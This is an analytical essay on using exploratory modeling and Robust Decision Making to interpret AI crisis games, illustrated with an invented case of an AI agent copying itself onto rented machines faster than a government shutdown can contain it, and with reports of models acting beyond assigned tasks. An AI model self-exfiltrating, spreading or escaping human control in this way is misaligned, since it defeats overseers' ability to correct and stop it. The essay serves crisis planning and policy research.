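# Exploratory modeling under deep uncertainty as a way to interpret AI crisis games

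## Prediction, deep uncertainty and exploratory modeling

Exploratory modeling is a way to study problems whose outcomes nobody can predict. Analysts run many plausible models, or one model under many different settings, to learn what follows from different assumptions, without treating any single run as a forecast. The method originated at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, where Steven Bankes described it in the early 1990s while working on a US Army project about the value of intelligence and electronic warfare in combat. Analysts have since used it in water management, energy, flood protection and national defense.

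Crisis games serve a similar purpose but use people instead of programs. In a wargame, people make decisions in a simulated conflict or crisis and face the consequences. In a tabletop exercise, participants discuss how they would respond to a prepared crisis, often with no opposing players. Some of these games now involve crises caused by AI systems, such as an AI agent copying itself out of its developer's computers. What people can learn from these games depends on a distinction Bankes drew for computer models, and on the kind of uncertainty that makes it matter.

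### Deep uncertainty

An insurer can price car accidents without knowing who will crash next year, because it has decades of claims, a settled idea of what causes accidents, and a measure of loss, money, that everyone accepts. Under deep uncertainty, some of this knowledge or agreement is missing. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, defined it as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of three things: which conceptual model describes the main forces at work, what probabilities to give the key variables, or how to value the possible outcomes. According to Kwakkel's *Managing deep uncertainty*, people in this position can still list plausible futures, but they cannot rank them by likelihood or importance.

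AI crises fit every part of the definition, and loss of control is the clearest case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this definition because it excludes lesser incidents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) explicitly includes cases where people passively cede control as well as those where AI systems actively undermine it. The term already appears in a California statute and in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but according to Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), policymakers still lack a shared understanding of what it concretely means.

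Accounts of how such a crisis would unfold differ just as much. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, the Institute for Security and Technology expects loss of control to emerge gradually, as models gain influence across social and economic life. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents could become capable of seizing the internet within six to twelve months if companies did not put more time into safeguards (Veiga 2026, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*). A game designer who follows the Institute would have players track slow-moving indicators over simulated years, while one who starts from Amodei's swarm might give them hours.

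Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree about both the probability and the severity of loss of control, and they call its likelihood, nature and timing "unusually ambiguous". *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) scored existing experiments on whether each one measured the property it was meant to measure, covered that property fully, and would produce the same result outside the laboratory. The review concluded that current and near-term models may have some of the properties that loss of control would require, but that the evidence is still too weak to establish it, a finding that nobody can turn into a probability. It attributed the weakness to an immature science of evaluation and warned against reading it as a sign of low risk.

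Real incidents provide some data on how an AI crisis might start. In July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both said that their models had acted on their own, beyond the tasks they had been given, as Veiga also reported. These incidents provide almost no data on how a crisis would end, because regaining control was neither extremely costly nor impossible in any of them.

The parties also value the outcomes differently. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Not all of their colleagues agreed, despite having access to much the same facts. Some of that disagreement is surely about the size of the risk, but some is about how much benefit people would give up to reduce it. In a crisis, the parties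 would disagree more sharply, over how many businesses and hospitals a government may cut off from their computing services to stop one agent.

Analysts can treat too much as deeply uncertain. A reader of Kwakkel's essay objected that people often claim deep uncertainty when they have not worked hard enough to reach agreement, and that anyone who can list a set of futures can usually say something about which are more likely. Kwakkel replied that disagreement over probabilities is typical of large, long-lived decisions, but he accepted that many problems mix deeply uncertain factors with others that ordinary risk analysis can handle. AI crises also mix the two. For example, a drill can measure how long a ministry needs to reach a cloud company's duty officer at three in the morning, so a game designer who treats that delay as unknowable discards useful information.

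### Models that experiment can check, and models that it cannot

*Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis* (Bankes, 1992) divides computer models into predictive and exploratory ones. A predictive model is one that people have checked against observation well enough to use its outputs as forecasts. The check can be a laboratory experiment or a test of whether the model reproduces a historical outcome from the historical starting conditions. An exploratory model is one for which no such check is available. The journal article that followed, *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (Bankes, 1993), calls the predictive kind "consolidative" because its builder consolidates known facts into one package and uses it as a stand-in for the real system.

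Bankes argued that successful models differed from policy models in having predictions that experiments could verify. Critics at the time blamed the poor record of policy models on their size or on clumsy software, but some very large models written with primitive tools had been enormously successful, including digital wind tunnels and codes that simulate nuclear explosions. A handful of examples would not prove this alone, but he also gave reasons why validation fails elsewhere, and those can be examined case by case. The necessary experiments may be impossible, the historical record too thin, or the theory too immature. The starting conditions may be guesswork, and in a strongly nonlinear system a modest error in the inputs can produce a very large error in the results. A severe AI crisis presents nearly all of these obstacles. Nobody can stage one several times, none has yet run its full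 course, and nobody knows which system, company or country it would begin with.

This distinction needs two qualifications. First, even a predictive model is never proved true. Oreskes (1994), in *Verification Validation and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, pointed out that a proposition can be proved true only in a closed system, one that nothing outside can disturb. She gives the example of promising to stay home and revise a paper if it rains. It rains and she is out, but the promise was still a true statement of what she intended. Trust in a predictive model therefore rests on its record, which is weaker than proof. Second, validation comes in degrees. Bigelow and Davis (2003), in *Assessing the Validity of Uncertain Models*, describe it as fairly straightforward where theory is settled and data are reliable, as they are for some parts of many models. Bankes agreed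 that testing those parts is worthwhile, but argued that a model with well-tested parts can still be far too uncertain as a whole to forecast with.

People who distrust a model tend to add more to it. Bankes illustrated the problem with this in a fictional story. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff commission a combat simulation that includes every factor anyone considers important. It grows to several million lines of code and needs hundreds of thousands of input values. Each case takes so long to set up that the staff can run only a few, and no one can fully explain a given result. The project eventually fails because the model is too large and complex, and work on a successor begins immediately.

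When a model makes testable predictions, a new detail is justified if it improves them, and among models that predict equally well, the simplest is preferred. When a model makes no testable predictions, people mistakenly judge it by completeness instead, so the model that includes more looks better. But each added mechanism has its own settings that somebody has to guess. *Robust fisheries management strategies under deep uncertainty* likewise observes that attempts to improve prediction of fish stocks often make a model more complex, which increases the number of uncertain factors.

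Suppose, for example, that a government agency learns that an AI agent has copied itself onto 10 rented machines. The agency can order cloud companies to cut off every suspect account at once, which will also hit innocent customers, or it can spend 24 hours verifying the report first. In a very simple model, the number of machines running the agent doubles at a fixed interval, and one coordinated sweep can shut down at most 100 of them. If the agency verifies first, it will face 20 machines if the number doubles every 24 hours, which the sweep can handle, but 160 if it doubles every 6 hours, which is too many. The sweep still works after the delay only if the doubling time is at least about 7.2 hours.

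All of these numbers are invented, and nobody could look up the true doubling time for a crisis that has not happened. If a programmer added the location of every machine, the staff rosters of the cloud companies and the hourly price of computing power, the model would resemble the world much more closely, but the doubling time would still be a guess. Realistic detail in a game can mislead in the same way. Mock news bulletins and a replica of the government's situation room may help players take their roles seriously, but they provide no evidence about how fast an agent spreads.

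The 6-hour run shows that in this model, with these assumptions, verification fails if the copies double that quickly. It does not show that verification will fail in a real crisis. For this reason Bankes described a run of an exploratory model as an experiment on the model itself. Hodges (1991), in *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model*, called a model "bad" if data contradict it or nobody has been able to check it. He held that such a model can give insight only into the assertions that went into it. That insight is useful when it leads the user to learn something about the world. In the invented example, the agency now has a reason to ask engineers whether anything prevents an agent from renting new machines faster than every seven hours or so. The model helped the agency find this question, but the answer would have to come from the engineers.

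An analyst learns little from one run, because its result may depend on whichever guess the analyst made, so exploratory modeling emphasizes many runs. Bankes wrote that the main result of an exploratory model is its sensitivity analysis, which shows how far the outputs move when the inputs change. For a predictive model, this analysis is a check at the end, and a busy team may skimp on it.

### Robust Decision Making and predict-then-act planning

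Critics call the usual approach to quantitative planning "predict-then-act". Analysts use the evidence to make a best estimate of the future, then recommend the action that does best if the estimate is right. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, accept that this works well when predictions are accurate and undisputed. They warn that otherwise the parties may argue about the forecast and never reach a decision, or may agree on a forecast and choose a plan to suit it that fails when events turn out differently.

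Robust Decision Making (RDM) reverses the order by starting with a proposed strategy. Analysts use exploratory modeling to test the strategy across many futures, find where it fails, and revise it. Each future is one combination of settings of the uncertain factors. A strategy is robust if it does acceptably well, by some stated measure, across a wide range of futures. Lempert and colleagues describe a cycle of four steps and illustrate each with the case of the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water agency in southern California.

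The cycle begins with structuring the decision, when the decision makers name their goals, their possible strategies and the factors they are unsure of. The agency's 25-year plan, adopted in 2005, aimed to increase its use of groundwater by 75 percent and of recycled water by 600 percent, but did not consider climate change. When RAND helped to revisit the plan in 2007, the uncertain factors included the future climate, the price of imported water and the agency's own ability to meet its targets. The participants defined failure as a total cost, including the cost of shortages, at least 20 percent above the original best estimate.

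Next, analysts generate cases. RAND ran a computer model of the plan under 200 sets of assumptions, and the plan failed in 120 of them. That count depends on which assumptions the analysts chose to vary and how widely they varied them, so it does not mean the plan has a 60 percent chance of failing. Treating it as a probability would turn the exercise back into a forecast.

The useful information came from the third step, scenario discovery, in which analysts search the runs for the few conditions that best separate failures from successes. Three of the six uncertain factors mattered, and only in combination: a drop in precipitation of 10 percent or more, a decline in the share of precipitation reaching the aquifers, and larger-than-expected climate effects on imported water. The agency could then discuss a specific vulnerability without first settling how the climate would change.

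The last step is to weigh the trade-offs. The number of failures fell from 120 to about 30 when the plan kept the same near-term actions but added a check every five years, with corrections if the gap between supply and demand had grown too large. Adding every available improvement would have removed almost all the failures, but the plan would have been much harder to carry out. The agency chose an option between these two, which failed in 25 cases. If none of the options had been acceptable, the participants would have gone back to the first step with new ones.

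A second case from the same summary shows how much the order of work can matter. In 2007 Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance, and wanted to know whether it would save or cost taxpayers money. That depended partly on how generously future Congresses would compensate uninsured owners. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury needed one figure for their estimates and used zero, which made the guarantee look expensive. RAND's analysts varied compensation from none to all of the uninsured losses, along with 16 other factors. They found that the guarantee saved money over a very wide range of assumptions, and that almost any figure other than zero would have reversed the official conclusion. RAND is reporting the success of its own method, which is a reason for caution, but the logic can be followed without relying on RAND's word. The official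 result depended on a single convenient assumption, and varying that assumption revealed the dependence.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI. Mengesha argues that the safety policies of the leading AI companies concentrate on prevention and leave institutions without a way to coordinate when prevention fails. One situation the policies do not cover is much like the invented example. A model copies itself out of a company's control but does not then improve itself, so nobody can tell how dangerous it is. Mengesha recommends RDM as an alternative to planning on contested forecasts. He also proposes a public registry in which companies, cloud providers and agencies would file in advance how they intend to respond to a set of specified crises. He observes that parties who cannot agree on how likely a crisis is can still disclose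 what they would do in one.

Mengesha proposes this but does not run an RDM analysis of an AI crisis. Doing so would be harder than the RAND cases suggest. The water agency had a working model that linked rainfall, investment and cost. An AI crisis depends heavily on what a minister, a company's lawyers or a rival government decide within a few hours, and there is no accepted model of those decisions. In a game, people take those roles and make the decisions themselves.

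### Games and computer runs

A play is one complete running of a game with one group of players. A scenario is the written situation that presents one future to the players. Lempert, Popper and Bankes use the word differently, to mean a future paired with a strategy. Adjudication means deciding what results from the players' moves. In the invented example, the organizers could adjudicate by a fixed rule, under which the sweep fails whenever more than 100 machines are infected. They could also let an umpire judge whether the sweep works, or feed the players' moves into the doubling model and announce the result.

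The most obvious difference between a play and a computer run is that the run is easy to repeat. A computer given the same program, inputs and random numbers will produce the same result each time, and an analyst can change one setting, hold the rest fixed and run the model a thousand times overnight. A play takes up a day or more of many busy people's time. It cannot be repeated exactly, because new players bring different habits and returning players already know the story. When two plays end differently, the cause may be the scenario, the people, the adjudication or chance.

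Programs and games also differ in where their assumptions are kept. Someone has to write a program's assumptions into the code before it will run, even if they are then hard to find. In a game, many assumptions stay in the heads of the players and the umpire, which makes a result harder to trace but is also the reason for inviting people. Suppose the small model in the invented example assumes that cloud companies obey the agency's order within the hour. In a game, a player acting as a company's lawyer might refuse to comply without a court order. No number of runs of the model would have produced that refusal, because the modeler had not included it among the uncertain factors.

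In their 2003 book, Lempert and colleagues described the strengths of people and computers as complementary. People recognize patterns, form new hypotheses and draw on practical knowledge that is difficult to write as equations. They are poor at following long chains of consequences. Research by Gary Klein, cited in the book, found that people's mental simulations usually involve no more than three key variables and six changes of state. Computers can trace long chains and search for counterexamples without the fatigue or attachment to a favorite plan that can affect people. These roles can overlap, since RAND built automated war games in which programs could take the place of human teams.

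None of this establishes that Bankes's argument for computer models also applies to games. He set aside the use of models in games for training and discussed only analytic studies. Much of his argument also depends on running many cases with little effort, which human games do not allow. But a policy model cannot predict because there is nothing to check it against, and replacing the program with people does not solve that problem. Bankes concluded that a study using models produces a chain of reasoning, in which a model run may supply one link. The remaining question is what a game can support if it cannot forecast an AI crisis.

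## What one play of a game can and cannot show

If a crisis game cannot forecast, one play can directly show at most what happened given a particular scenario, set of players and set of outcome rules. A model run supplies a similar conditional link in a chain of reasoning, which Bankes expressed as "if we assume X, then Y follows computationally".

One run of a computer model is enough to prove that a result follows from the model's assumptions, because the program repeats its results exactly. Players need not act the same way each time. Another lawyer in the same role might have obeyed the order that this one refused. One play of a game therefore shows that a result can occur under the stated conditions, but not that it must occur or usually would.

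The outcome of a play also depends on both the players' decisions and the game's rules. Suppose the organizers of the invented game tell the players that the copies double every 6 hours. The players still spend 24 hours verifying the report, and the sweep fails, as it did in the model. The players chose to wait, but the doubling rule determined that a 24-hour wait would fail. Reporting that "the game showed that verification leads to loss of control" would present a consequence of that rule as something observed in play. It would be more accurate to report that officials who knew the doubling time still chose to verify, and that this was too slow under the organizers' rule. The effects of decisions and rules are harder to separate when an umpire judges the outcome, because the umpire's judgment works as an unwritten model.

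### Five arguments and what a game can add to each

According to Bankes, the output of a model that cannot predict has a particular meaning for policy only as part of an argument. He named several arguments that such models can support. Human games are well suited to some of these and nearly useless for others.

The simplest use of a single play is as an existence proof. One plausible model can refute a mistaken "common sense" belief about what always or never happens, because a single counterexample is enough. If officials in the invented example believe that no cloud company would refuse a government order in an emergency, the lawyer's refusal means they can no longer hold that belief in its absolute form.

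Games are good at producing such counterexamples. *How Should We Study Global Environmental Problems?* (Parson, 1996) describes a 1990 simulation of plans to create an internal market in Britain's National Health Service. Under budget pressure, participants playing the new purchasers of health care pressed hospitals to lower the quality of care. The planners had not anticipated that the parties would need to negotiate measures of quality in advance. However, a counterexample does not disprove a claim about what usually happens. Companies may usually comply even if one refuses, or several do. The player also has to be a credible stand-in, since a refusal by a student playing a lawyer would reveal little about companies.

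Models can also help assemble a list of worst cases, so that a cautious decision maker can pick the option whose worst case is least bad. For the invented agency, the list might include an agent that outgrows the sweep, a company that refuses to cooperate, and a minister who reverses the order after a hospital loses its records. Players are a good source of new entries, especially if one team's job is to make the plan fail. Thomas Schelling, an economist who defended crisis games at RAND in the 1960s, valued them for adding to the list of "things you would never have thought of" (quoted by Parson). But no number of plays can show that the list is complete, and one missing entry can reverse the choice. For example, an immediate cutoff may look safer only because nobody has yet thought of the worst thing it could cause.

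An a fortiori argument extends a conclusion from one case to another where it should hold even more strongly. Hodges divided it into three parts: some condition makes a policy preferable, that condition marks a boundary of the real situation, and any departure from it in reality favors the policy further. His example is JANUS, a combat simulation in which new weapons work as advertised and nothing breaks down at a bad moment. A weapon that disappoints in JANUS would do worse in combat, so the simulation can justify rejecting that weapon, but it cannot justify buying one that does well, because real combat is harder. For the same reason, a tabletop exercise in which everyone cooperates and the plan works cannot justify adopting the plan.

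Suppose the organizers of the invented game give the officials every advantage. The companies obey at once, the agent does not hide, and the copies double only every 8 hours. If verification took 24 hours, there would be 80 infected machines, which the sweep can handle. But the players take 30 hours to decide who may sign the order, and by then there are about 135. If officials miss the deadline under these easy conditions, they would surely miss it in a real crisis.

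That conclusion is weaker than the one about weapons because officials, unlike weapons, may hurry or freeze when the danger is real. Hodges's third part requires all the differences between the test and reality to point the same way, and for human behavior the direction is often unknown. *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises* (Averch and Lavin 1964), an early RAND study, used three gaming experiments to compare decisions and the escalation of violence in games with those in real crises. Without such evidence, a designer should use a fortiori arguments only for obstacles that effort cannot remove, such as the lack of a law giving anyone the power to order the shutdown.

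Hodges also warned that complexity weakens these arguments, because each added parameter needs a bound in the right direction. If a game designer adds a stock market crash and a hostile news report to the easy scenario above, the designer can no longer say that the scenario is easier than reality.

The most ambitious argument Bankes described rests on a result that holds in every plausible model. For the invented agency, that result might be that an order always takes effect within a day if the agency has agreed on a procedure with the companies beforehand, whatever the doubling time and whoever is in office. Nobody can check every model, so the argument has to extend findings from a finite sample to the whole set. In *Robust policy analysis for complex open systems*, Bankes acknowledged that such reasoning is inductive, and he described software that searches for counterexamples.

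Human games cannot provide a large enough sample. Suppose the order takes effect within a day in all ten plays of the invented game. If the true failure rate were one play in four, ten successes in a row would still occur about 6 percent of the time. Even this calculation overstates the evidence, because it treats the plays as independent, although they share a designer and a set of rules, and ignores the futures that the ten plays did not cover. Games are more useful for refuting a general claim than for supporting it, because one credible exception disproves it.

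Finally, modeling can identify a case in which rival models predict different outcomes. Suppose one adviser to the invented agency thinks officials delay because they lack information, while another thinks they delay because nobody wants the blame for cutting off a hospital. In most scenarios, both explanations predict delay. But if the organizers give the players a fully confirmed report in the first hour, the first adviser would expect a prompt order, and the second would expect the delay to continue.

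Players have an advantage over a program only on questions about people. Their behavior is not settled in advance, whereas a program would only reproduce the account its author wrote into it. No play can decide between two theories of how fast agents copy themselves, for example, because the organizers set the speed.

Even on the human question, one play proves little, since this group may be unusually bold. The organizers would need to compare several groups that receive the early report with several that do not. Niblack and Kanter (1990), in *Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World*, designed a crisis game for such comparisons. They recorded the play for later analysis and could change a key variable and run the game again, although a rerun repeats only the scenario and the rules, not the players. They noted that traditional political-military games do not usually meet these requirements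 for recording and rerunning play.

### Suggestion, persuasion and training

Games can do more than support an argument, and how to judge a game's quality depends on its purpose. Hodges listed six legitimate uses for a bad model and how to evaluate each. The table applies his list to AI crisis games, with invented examples.

| Use in Hodges's list | What it could mean for an AI crisis game | How to judge it |
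|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping | Staff update the emergency contacts of cloud companies because the game needs them | Whether the contacts are correct |
| Part of an automatic management system | Nothing, since a game is too slow and costly to steer routine decisions | Does not apply |
| A fortiori argument | Officials lack a needed legal power even in the easiest scenario | Whether every departure from reality makes the task easier |
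| Aid to thinking | A player's refusal leads the agency to check its legal powers | How many good ideas it yields for the money |
| Selling an idea | A minister plays the game and agrees to fund an emergency team | Whether the idea has support from outside the game |
| Training | Officials rehearse issuing a shutdown order | Whether they do it better afterwards |

Realism matters much less in this list than game designers might expect, and in training it can even be a drawback. Hodges described simulators for railroad engineers in which the telegraph poles seen through the side windows appeared to flicker at certain speeds, distracting the trainees. Some simulators replaced the poles with an unrealistic black-and-white zebra pattern that did not distract them. The US Army trained brigades against an extremely skilled home team that knew the terrain, so that the units' mistakes would have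 consequences. Hodges pointed out that this made the results harder to use in analysis, because the home team's unrealistic advantages might explain a defeat. An AI crisis game with an almost unbeatable agent may be excellent practice, but the officials' defeat would be poor evidence about their plan.

Using a game to sell an idea carries a different danger, because a vivid illustration of how an AI crisis might unfold can lead the audience to treat it as a finding. A client looking at an architect's scale model can see that it only represents the building. A game's limits are less obvious, so organizers have to tell the audience that it is only an illustration.

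Hodges was even harsher about the claim that models are valuable because they generate ideas. He imagined a research team that prepares briefing charts with blanks in place of the numbers, pays his 15-year-old nephew to fill them in, and keeps only the sets of charts it can explain. He argued that this team would be in the same logical position as one that got its numbers from a combat model, because in both cases the numbers only suggest ideas, and the team has to find out some other way whether they are true. The nephew would cost far less than the model, though he would produce more useless charts.

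This comparison is uncomfortable for anyone who brings thirty officials together for a two-day game. Parson, a policy scholar who designed simulations of climate negotiations, gives the best answer. He argued that games provide more useful insight into how other parties might respond than speculation does, even speculation by the same people. Players act for separate interests, often without knowing what the others are deciding, and their combined decisions can produce a result that none of them would have proposed in a discussion. This is plausible, and the health service case fits it. But Parson supported his argument with examples, and a few successes cannot show that the same officials would have missed the same insights in an ordinary discussion.

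Parson's chapter *What Can You Learn from a Game?* also appeared in 1996. According to the blog post *Parson* (2007), the chapter assesses games for four purposes: experiments, instructing decision makers, creativity and insight, and combining knowledge from different fields. Parson found games unsuitable for most experiments because organizers cannot easily replicate them under controlled conditions. He was also doubtful about using them to teach decision makers the essentials of a complex problem, since this assumes that the designers' insights are true, important and lasting, and that participants do not already understand the problem better. He thought most of the value so far lay in creativity and insight. He considered combining knowledge promising, but few games had attempted it.

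The two lists agree on the main point. Hodges wrote that a bad model can suggest but cannot reveal truth, and Parson held that games can reach heuristic goals but cannot predict or test hypotheses. Schwabe (1994), in *An Introduction to Analytic Gaming*, likewise described the output of a good game as increased understanding and denied that gaming is a method of solution. Parson also regarded participants as inquirers as well as objects of study and wanted them to have the standing to criticize the design, which has no counterpart in Hodges's list. Unlike a program, a cloud company's engineer can object that the scenario's assumptions are silly, and in a good debriefing that objection may be more useful than the outcome.

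### Are games a kind of model?

Treating a play like a model run assumes that human gaming is a form of modeling, which is an old point of dispute. The RAND analyst Paul Davis noticed a "schism" over this at a 2016 wargaming workshop, according to remarks reproduced in The Dupuy Institute's *Paul Davis (RAND) on Bugaboos*. One group believed "intuitively and viscerally" that human gaming, though powerful, is just a subset of modeling, while the other believed with equal conviction that it is something very different.

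Davis traced the split to the 1950s, when writers on defense analysis wanted to replace hand-waving with scientific, quantitative methods. They favored "closed" models, which give reproducible results because they have no human players. The Defense Department later standardized its scenarios and data sets, and "data" came to cover everything from facts to highly uncertain assumptions about what commanders would decide. Standardization gave policymakers a common baseline and made it harder for advocates to hide convenient assumptions. It also encouraged disdain for other methods, such as board games, and in Davis's view the analysis of uncertainty remained seriously inadequate. He called the division between quantitative and qualitative work a "bugaboo" because many soft phenomena can be described with numbers that are imprecise but still meaningful.

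Definitions do not settle whether wargaming is separate from modeling. In *Wargaming and analysis*, Perla (2007) rejected the use of "wargaming" for any type of modeling, including computer simulations without players, yet his own definition begins with "a warfare model or simulation". Hanley's definition in *Changing DoD's Analysis Paradigm* (2017) opens with the same words. *Modeling and Simulation, Experimentation, and Wargaming*, by Page, treats the three activities in its title as separate but related methods. Davis combined a model and a game in a study of crisis planning on the Korean peninsula, building the model first and then using a game in Seoul to find what it lacked (*Illustrating a Model-Game-Model Paradigm for Using Human Wargames in Analysis*, 2017). In *An Analysis-Centric View of Wargaming, Modeling, Simulation, and Analysis*, Davis (2022) described this as only one way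 to connect games with analysis.

A person judging an AI crisis game does not have to decide whether it is a model or an experiment. If it is a model, it is an unvalidated one, and the restrictions on such models apply. If it is closer to an experiment, because the players are real people whose behavior nobody programmed, the judge still has to ask whether behavior in the game carries over to a real crisis. Parke, a philosopher of science, argues that experiments do not in general support stronger inferences than simulations do, and that any advantage depends on the context.

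The second camp has a point that players' reasons may stay hidden, which makes it hard to know what a move shows. The lawyer in the invented example may have refused because of a statute, out of loyalty to customers, or because the briefing paper was ambiguous. The agency would learn something about companies only from the first two reasons.

Parson considered games transparent in this respect because organizers can ask players why they acted as they did and what would have changed their minds. The answers help, but players can misremember or tidy up their reasons. He also conceded that participants with established positions may act to bolster the views they hold outside the game. Good records made during play would provide a check, but they are uncommon. Jacquelyn Schneider, who studies wargames, told the Hoover Institution that she had to publish the full design and data of her three-year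 series so that others could replicate it, and that the Defense Department generally does not do this. In the archives she has used, data explaining players' actions generally exist only where a stenographer sat with the control team.

Vividness makes these problems worse. People who have spent a day losing control of an imaginary AI agent will remember it, and Parson warned that such experiences make people too confident in whatever lesson seems to follow. In defense of games, he added that decision makers are also too confident in lessons from their own careers and from striking episodes in history, which are tiny samples of complicated events too. That is true, but decision makers should still be warned that a game is another such sample.

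### Possible in the game and possible in the world

A skeptic can accept all of this and still object that a game's outcome only reflects what its designer put in. Suppose the scenario in the invented example lets the agent rent machines without passing a payment check. The agent spreads, the sweep fails, and the organizers announce that an AI agent could outrun a government. They have shown that this can happen in their game, but whether it can happen in the world depends on the payment checks they left out.

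People have made this mistake in very high-stakes games. Parson cites a US Air Force war game whose director concluded that the United States could force concessions from the Soviet Union by using nuclear weapons selectively against military targets, without starting a general nuclear war. He also cites the rigged naval war games that helped persuade senior Japanese commanders to authorize the Battle of Midway. Designers can also bias a game unintentionally through their choice of participants, the hints they give, or their view of what is relevant. The sociologist Paul Starr warned in The American Prospect (1994) that people forget that simulations depend on the models built into them.

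Part of the trouble is that "possible" can mean several things. It can mean that the rules of the game allow an event, that the event is consistent with everything anyone knows, or that someone has shown it could happen because each step rests on something known to happen. The 6-hour doubling time in the invented example meets the first standard by design. As a serious proposal about real agents, it might well meet the second. It would meet the third only if, for instance, engineers had opened accounts and started machines at that pace with the tools an agent would have.

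Under deep uncertainty, the second standard, that nobody can prove the scenario impossible, is very weak. When little is known about how agents spread, almost any doubling time meets it, including six minutes. A designer who defends a scenario this way describes the state of knowledge but tells the audience almost nothing about AI agents. The same defense would work for a scenario in which the agent gives up and deletes itself.

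Philosophers have compared simulations with both models and experiments. Grüne-Yanoff and Weirich review this literature in *The Philosophy and Epistemology of Simulation* and conclude that several features set simulations apart. Human games complicate the comparison because the designer wrote the scenario but not the players' decisions. When an experienced lawyer refuses an order in a game, someone with real training has judged refusal to be sensible on the facts presented. That judgment comes closer to the third standard than anything the rules produced, but it still falls short because the lawyer had no angry chief executive on the phone and no hospital waiting for its records.

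A game's result can surprise its designer and still follow from what the designer wrote into it. Even simulations without any players can surprise their makers, as Parke argues against the view that only experiments really do so. Surprise is also a poor guide to truth. Hodges observed that when a bad model contradicts a prior belief, the cause is usually an error in the data or the code, or an artifact of some specific assumption, and the result disappears on examination. In a game, a badly worded briefing paper can produce the same kind of misleading surprise.

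Bankes's answer to the skeptic is that the argument, not the model, should justify the conclusion. He compared the computer to a blackboard. People use a blackboard to work through details they cannot hold in their heads, but nobody finds a conclusion persuasive because it came from one. The finished argument may not mention a model at all. By the same reasoning, it does not matter that the designer wrote the scenario, as long as each step the conclusion needs has support from outside the game.

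Parson retells a story from Schelling that illustrates this. During an exercise about a Soviet invasion of northern Iran, a military planner realized that Tehran had about ten times as much jet fuel available as everyone had thought, because households there cooked with kerosene, which aircraft could also burn. The scenario may have been wrong in every detail, but anyone could confirm the kerosene supply without referring to the game.

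This reply greatly reduces the role of the play. If outside support establishes the conclusion, the play adds nothing to the proof. Once the agency in the invented example has read the statute and found that it cannot compel the companies, it no longer needs the lawyer's refusal as evidence. The play raised the question, but the agency might have reached the same question by paying a lawyer to read the plan for an hour. Reports that four of six groups lost control of the agent also become much less interesting, since that count supports no step in the argument.

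No record exists of how a minister behaves when an AI agent is spreading and every option will hurt someone. A play with a former minister may be the best observation available, and it is worth using. But without outside evidence, the step from that person's choice to a real minister's choice remains an assumption, and the organizers have to label it as one.

Hodges describes a RAND program manager who defended a study based on a combat model called TAC-SAGE. The manager said the study reported a conclusion suggested by the model only if the analysts could justify it independently. A game report that followed this rule might be short, but each finding would come with a statute, measurement or expert testimony that readers could check.

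## Choosing the decision, the uncertainties and the scenarios to play

The design of a game should begin with a choice that somebody has to make, because a finding that doesn't bear on such a choice is of little use, even if readers can check it. Bankes called this approach question-driven. The analyst starts with a policy question and then works out which models, or in this case which plays, would help to answer it. Designers may be tempted to start with a frightening story about an AI crisis instead, and to look for lessons afterwards in whatever the players did.

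*The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023) describes a wargame built this way for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. The CSIS team wanted to know whether a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2026 would succeed, which variables would affect the outcome most, and what each side would lose. They considered adapting an existing game, but every candidate had been designed for another purpose. Commercial wargames have to give both sides a path to victory, so they are unsuitable for finding out who would win. A game that American war colleges use for teaching gave the latest American and Chinese fighters a 50 percent chance of destroying each other in an attack, although loss rates in most past conflicts were below 1 percent per sortie. Two other institutes had run similar games, but those focused on how political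 leaders decide whether to escalate. The CSIS team wrote the main political decisions into the scenarios and left the players to fight the war.

The designer of an AI crisis game has to make the same kind of choice about each uncertain human decision, such as whether cloud companies cooperate. The designer can either set the decision as a condition or leave it to a player and observe it as behavior. If the organizers write into the scenario that the companies cooperate, no player can discover that a company would refuse. The lawyer in the invented example could refuse only because the organizers had left the matter to a player. But then they could not be sure that any play would include a refusal, and without one they would learn nothing about how officials cope with it.

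### Sorting the problem into four lists

Lempert, Popper and Bankes, in their 2003 book for RAND, organized this kind of planning into a framework called XLRM. X stands for exogenous uncertainties, the factors outside the decision makers' control that may determine whether a strategy succeeds. L stands for policy levers, the near-term actions that make up the strategies. R stands for relationships, the ways the factors and actions combine to produce an outcome. M stands for measures, the standards by which decision makers and other interested people rank the results. The order of the letters is only a custom, and a game designer does better to start with L and M, because the uncertainties that matter depend on what the choices are and what would count as a bad result.

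The book uses the framework to examine which near-term policies would help secure both economic growth and a healthy environment over the twenty-first century. The table shows some of the book's entries beside those for the invented AI crisis.

| List | Sustainability study | Invented AI crisis |
|---|---|---|
| X: uncertainties | Growth rates, resilience of the environment, population, values of future leaders | Speed of spread, time needed to identify the cause, cooperation of firms |
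| L: levers | Policies to cut pollution per unit of output, near-term milestones | A broad or a targeted shutdown, its timing, agreements with firms |
| R: relationships | Equations in a computer model | Rules that turn the spread, the delays and the players' orders into an outcome |
| M: measures | Improvement in income per person, longevity and environmental quality | Damage from the AI agents and damage from the shutdown |

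To fill in X, the RAND team read the opposing camps in the debate and identified the assumptions, some unstated, that each camp's proposals depended on. Writers who feared collapse assumed that the environment sets physical limits to growth, while their opponents assumed that scarcity would always lead to new technology. A game designer can question experts in the same way. Someone confident that a targeted shutdown would contain an AI agent must be assuming that engineers can trace it quickly enough, and someone who thinks containment is hopeless must be assuming that it spreads too quickly. Where the two assumptions differ, the designer has a candidate for X.

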